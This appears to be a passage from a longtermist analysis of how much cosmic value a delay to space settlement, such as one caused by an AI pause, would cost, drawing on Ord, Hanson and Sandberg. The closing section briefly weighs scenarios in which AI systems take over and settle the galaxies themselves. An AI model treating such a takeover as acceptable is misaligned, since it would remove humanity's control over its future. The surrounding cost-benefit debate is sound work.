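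The researcher was broadly optimistic about all of these, though he thought the world would probably not end up relying on instructions sent after launch. Someone who wanted a say could buy a share of every ship and put a trusted delegate on board. He noted that if instructions were sent later, anyone who corrupted the people at home would also gain control of the ships.

He was optimistic mainly because he expected mature technology to let minds think perhaps a million times faster than biological humans do. At that rate, the 1,000 years of thought in *For A Deep Reflection* would take about nine hours, and the million years that MacAskill once mentioned would take one year. Groups could negotiate a detailed agreement about space before the first ship was ready, and waiting another year or two would lose very little.

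He therefore expects strong global coordination before settlement. He is much less sure that it would involve a wait long enough for biological humans to deliberate for themselves. He had imagined giving them ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded in the exchange that this might not be realistic. His best guess, which he does not consider very likely, is that fast-thinking systems would first reach agreements that protect slower people's shares. Many humans would then take years or decades to decide what to do with theirs, and ships could leave before they finish.

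Only slow human deliberation, among the kinds discussed in the exchange, could make much progress during a pause. If fast-thinking systems negotiate the agreement, they can't start until advanced AI arrives. A ten-year pause would then delay their agreement, and the launches that depend on it, by ten years.

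## What a year's delay costs in cosmic value

How much we lose by starting late depends mainly on how quickly galaxies move out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the loss at about three galaxies for each year of delay. That is about one five-billionth of everything we could reach. Both figures are correct, but they seem to support opposite conclusions about whether to hurry.

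### Three galaxies a year

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. In the standard cosmological model, which Ord uses, the distances between separate groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth today will travel for ever, but it will pass galaxies more and more slowly as the gaps ahead of it grow. It will never get beyond galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere inside that limit is the *affectable universe*, the region that something leaving here now at the speed of light could ever reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. (Ord's calculation gives 17.5 billion, which he rounds up because the counts are uncertain.)

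Light that leaves a year later loses one light year of travel, measured at today's distances, and never recovers it. The farthest distance it can ever reach is therefore one light year shorter. The shell of space it can no longer reach is only a light year thick, but it's so large that it contains about three galaxies on average.

The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a small percentage change in the radius changes the volume by three times that percentage. The yearly loss is therefore

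3 × 1/16.5 billion = 1/5.5 billion,

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. A ten-year delay costs just under two billionths.

| Delay to the start date | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 billionths |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group |

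The million-year reflection that MacAskill once mentioned would cost about one galaxy in 5,500.

Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay puts about the same share of them out of reach. At half the speed of light, the reachable sphere has half the radius and shrinks by half a light year per year, assuming the ships stop now and then to regain the speed they lose to the expansion of space. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe that leaves at half the speed of light and only coasts can travel about four billion light years. The yearly loss for such a probe is higher, but at most one part in 2.7 billion.

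Unsettled stars also keep burning during a delay, which is the loss Bostrom had in mind. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year uses up about a ten-billionth of its lifetime output. If starlight were the only useful energy, this would increase the loss from a year's delay by roughly half. But stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, according to Ord, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. For a civilisation that could use black holes this way, the lost starlight would be a small share of the available energy.

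A year's delay in departure also grows during the journey. Two ships that leave a year apart at the same speed arrive more than a year apart, because the space between them expands. Ord calculates that expansion at light speed would take 30 billion years to reach half of the available galaxies. By then, a one-year delay would have grown to about six years. Six years of starlight would still be a tiny loss, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

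Other estimates are similar. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, which draws on a 2013 post by Paul Christiano, argues that because the universe has existed for around ten billion years, it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying its potential much faster than one part in ten billion a year. The alignment researcher who expects strong coordination before settlement has guessed that the loss is a billionth a year, over five times Ord's figure. On that guess, a ten-year delay would lose ten billionths of the potential value.

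The standard cosmological model could be wrong. If dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, weakens enough, a civilization could keep reaching new galaxies without limit, and a late start would put none of them permanently out of reach. If dark energy grows stronger, it could tear galaxies and even atoms apart at a particular date, and a year's delay would mean a much greater loss. Ord says the measurements agree with the standard model to within about 10% but do not yet rule out the alternatives.

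### How three galaxies can be a tiny loss

The affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so losing one part in 5.5 billion each year means losing at least 5,000 stars every second. Like Bostrom's 10²⁹ lives per second, this number is far larger than anything at stake on Earth, but it is large because the total is so large, and the share lost is still tiny.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that what matters is the share of reachable galaxies lost, and he rejects a "grand strategy of haste". Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved either the civilisation's chance of surviving to launch or what it does with each galaxy by more than one part in five billion. For speed, a gain of one part in 16.5 billion would be enough, because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the speed.

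None of these comparisons depends on the total number of galaxies. Suppose a ten-year pause raises humanity's chance of surviving from 80% to 81%, and that survival leads to expansion. The higher chance of survival raises the expected number of galaxies by 1.25%, while the late start lowers it by two billionths. The gain is about seven million times the loss, whether the universe contains a thousand galaxies or 20 billion.

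The total value of the future doesn't cancel out when a delay is compared with something confined to Earth. Someone who adds up future lives as Bostrom did would have to rank avoiding a one-second delay to expansion above almost any benefit that ends with the present generation. The argument from lost stars is therefore most persuasive when it ignores how a pause affects risk. When that effect is included, the loss from delay and the effect of changed risk can both be measured as shares of the same future, and the loss from delay is by far the smaller.

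### What a late start removes from the future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also models how a delay would affect humanity's whole future. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces per year, so the area under it is the total value. A delay of *d* years shifts the curve to the right and fills the gap with *d* more years at the present level. Whether the end of the curve shifts too depends on what determines when humanity ends.

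The date might be fixed. If humanity lasts until the Sun burns out, for example, a slower start does not make the Sun last longer. The future gains *d* years at the present value per year, *v*₀, and loses *d* years at the final value, *v*ₑ:

loss ≈ (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*.

Or the date might move with progress. If humanity is going to invent something that soon kills everyone, a delay to all progress postpones the invention too. The shifted curve keeps its last years, and the extra years at the start are pure gain:

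gain ≈ *v*₀ × *d*.

Suppose humanity produces one unit of value a year now and will produce 1,000 a year at the end. A ten-year delay loses 9,990 units if the end date is fixed, and gains ten if the end also comes ten years later. Both figures assume that annual value changes little within ten years. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) lists asteroids and supervolcanoes among the causes that would fix the end date. Nuclear war, growing bureaucracy and using up resources too early would move it.

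A fixed end date suits cosmic expansion better. Stars burn out and galaxies recede regardless of human progress, and few disasters of our own making could end a civilisation spread over millions of galaxies, though vacuum decay or hostile self-replicating machines might. But the value in the last year is a poor measure of the loss, because most of the stars may have gone out by then. A late start postpones the rise to full scale but not this decline, so it shortens the peak. For changes like this, Ord replaces the final value with the value at the time the effect ends. He notes that Bostrom's 2003 paper was about a change of this kind.

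The two formulas leave out the lost galaxies. Losing galaxies lowers the whole curve slightly and permanently, so the loss grows with both the height of the curve and the length of the future. A civilisation that started a year late and stayed at full scale for a trillion years would lose a trillionth of the total value to the lost time and about 180 times as much to the lost galaxies.

The lost time may not matter. A civilisation that lived on stored matter instead of starlight could use the same stock a year later, so it would end a year later and lose only the galaxies that moved out of reach during the delay. The delay would also add one year at the present level. That year outweighs the lost galaxies only if the entire future is worth less than about 5.5 billion years like this one, which is hard to believe of a civilisation with billions of galaxies.

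The formula for a moving end date fits best if humanity destroys itself before it expands into space. In that case, a delay adds some ordinary years on Earth. Nobody knows which case applies, but Ord thinks the future could be a billion or more times as valuable per year as the present. If so, the possible loss from delay outweighs the possible gain unless the chance of successful expansion is below about one in a billion.

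He specifies that these results apply to a shift in all progress at once. A pause in AI development would hold back some kinds of progress more than others, and the effect of that unevenness on the chance of survival could matter far more than the shift.

### If other civilisations take the galaxies first

Ord calculates his figure as if the affectable universe were empty. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that other civilisations will occupy much of it. If evolution has to pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance that it has done so rises steeply with time. Many stars will burn for far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations ought to appear long after ours. They explain our early appearance by proposing that expanding, or "loud", civilisations will soon fill the universe,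 and that a species like ours can only arise before that happens.

Hanson and colleagues fit a model with three parameters: how often loud civilisations arise, how steeply the chance of one arising increases with time, and how fast they spread. They infer a speed close to that of light, because slower civilisations would probably be visible in the sky. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that if we expand, we will meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. They also estimate that each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so our share would be at most about 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

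Competition makes the total smaller but the yearly loss a larger part of it. Suppose we and our neighbours expand at the same speed. If we leave a year late, they advance for a year while we stand still, and we then split the remaining gap equally. Our territory ends up smaller in radius by half a year's travel. If we would otherwise have expanded for *T* years before meeting them, the share of our volume that we lose is

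3 × ½ ÷ *T* = 1.5/*T*.

Each year of delay would lose between one part in 1.3 billion and one part in 130 million of cosmic value, or four to 40 times Ord's figure. A ten-year delay would lose between eight and 75 billionths.

Neighbouring civilisations could be closer than the model suggests. A civilisation that spreads at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to us when its first light arrives, so the sky could look empty even while one was approaching. Ivliev adds that machines might spread without changing how their galaxies look, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence that no one is expanding. If we were to meet such a civilisation in only a million years, a ten-year delay would lose us 0.0015% of our territory. That is thousands of times Ord's figure, but improving the chance of survival by 0.0015% would still make up for it.

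Galaxies we lose to alien neighbours also aren't wasted. If aliens would create half as much value with a galaxy as we would, losing it to them forfeits only half its value. If they would create more than we would, our delay is a gain. *What Is At Stake?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes this as somewhat reassuring, since an astronomical amount of value depends on us but not all of it. It suggests we have perhaps a billion years to become a civilisation worth copying.

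### If energy is worth more in a colder universe

A patient civilisation might want to wait a very long time before using its resources. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that nobody has seen aliens because they may be waiting for the universe to cool. They call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the dormancy of some animals during hot summers.

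The argument comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. Empty space is now at about 2.7 K and will cool to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. In practice the gain could be much smaller. The paper considers a computer running at 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, which would reduce it to a factor of about 300 million.

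If a civilisation will not begin its main activity for hundreds of billions of years, starting to expand later does not reduce its time at full scale. It still loses galaxies, because it has to claim resources before they recede out of reach and protect them while it waits. The loss of one part in 5.5 billion for each year of delay therefore still applies.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the original argument for waiting, which assumes that a computer has to dump its waste heat into the cold of space. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, such as hot stars and cold planets. An ideal engine running between two of them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder into the colder one. The number of bits it can erase this way does not depend on how cold space is. Waiting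 begins to help only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has evened out every such temperature difference.

Their rebuttal looks right for the universe as it is now, though they warn that their model is crude for the distant future. In their account, starting late does lose some value, because matter that nobody controls keeps wasting its temperature differences, mostly by shining into empty space. They also find that the cooling of space gives a civilisation another reason to control as much matter as possible. So the two papers disagree about when to use the energy but agree that it's better to secure the territory early. Neither gives a reason to think that a year's delay matters much more than Ord's figure suggests.

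### Discounting later value

Economists usually value a benefit less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying all of cosmic expansion by a year reduces its present value by 1%, which is 55 million times Ord's figure. A ten-year delay reduces it by almost 10%.

But the same 1% discount rate removes most of that value. Anything a million years away counts for less than one part in 10⁴³⁰⁰ of its undiscounted value, so the distant galaxies are worth almost nothing and only the first few centuries of settlement matter. An opponent of a pause therefore can't use Bostrom's total together with this discount rate.

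Even at a much lower discount rate of one part in a million a year, the loss from a year's delay is 5,500 times Ord's figure, and a galaxy we reach in a billion years counts for almost nothing. Only a narrow range of discount rates falls between treating the far future as equal to the present and ignoring it.

Ord does not discount value just because it comes later. Some of the usual reasons for discounting apply to money, which is worth less to people in the future if they are richer, but not to wellbeing itself. He cites experiments in which people cared little about when someone else would receive a benefit, even if they were impatient for their own. The chance that humanity won't survive is a good reason to give later benefits less weight, but he would model it as a risk, because a fixed discount rate hides the fact that people can change that chance.

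### When more galaxies add little value

Most of the calculations so far assume that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, which is false on many moral views. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Losing one part in 5.5 billion of 20 billion galaxies then reduces the value by only about one part in 130 billion. If value depends on the average wellbeing of the people alive at each time, and life is equally good everywhere, losing the galaxies doesn't reduce it. On a critical-level view, a delay is an improvement if the settlers' wellbeing would have been below the critical level.

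How much a delay matters also depends on whether distant settlements have to stay in touch. Sandberg and colleagues point out that some goals, such as sharing knowledge across a whole civilisation, gain little from galaxies that will later lose contact with one another. For a civilisation with such goals, the useful territory is a single cluster held together by gravity. The Local Group will never recede from us, and other clusters will stay within reach for billions of years, so such a civilisation would lose almost no useful territory by starting a few decades later.

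Views like these usually make a late start matter less, but they can also reduce the value of avoiding extinction. Someone who thinks a single flourishing planet already achieves most of what matters has less reason to fear losing the other galaxies, whether through a pause or a catastrophe. How long and how well people live on that one planet would still be at stake.

### Why a cheap delay is not a free pause

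A ten-year delay would lose only two billionths of the galaxies, but a pause has other downsides. Carlsmith puts the background risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% a year, which is more than five million times the yearly loss of galaxies. If advanced AI would remove even a millionth of that risk, a year without it would do more harm through the extra risk than through the lost galaxies. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* stresses a further risk, that of lasting stagnation.

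A pause may also prevent less cosmic loss than its supporters think because, as Barnett points out, AI systems that took over could still settle the galaxies. If the machines' future were as valuable as ours, preventing a takeover would save no cosmic value, and the two billionths lost to delay would be a net loss. But suppose a ten-year pause lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point. It then saves more cosmic value than it loses unless the machines' future is worth at least 99.99998% of ours. Few people could be that confident about what such machines would value, or even whether they would be conscious. Someone who expects the machines' future to be better than ours, however, would have to count a successful pause as a loss.

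On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone in particular, and failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. If only people who already exist count, lost galaxies matter very little, and the question is whether people alive now will live long enough to benefit from AI. Bostrom takes this approach in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. At Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75% a year, about 7% of people alive now would die during a ten-year delay. If AI would have brought treatments in time to save them, they lose decades of life or more, even if expansion begins on the same date. But if AI would have killed the people alive now, the delay gives them up to ten more years, and perhaps a safer system at the end.
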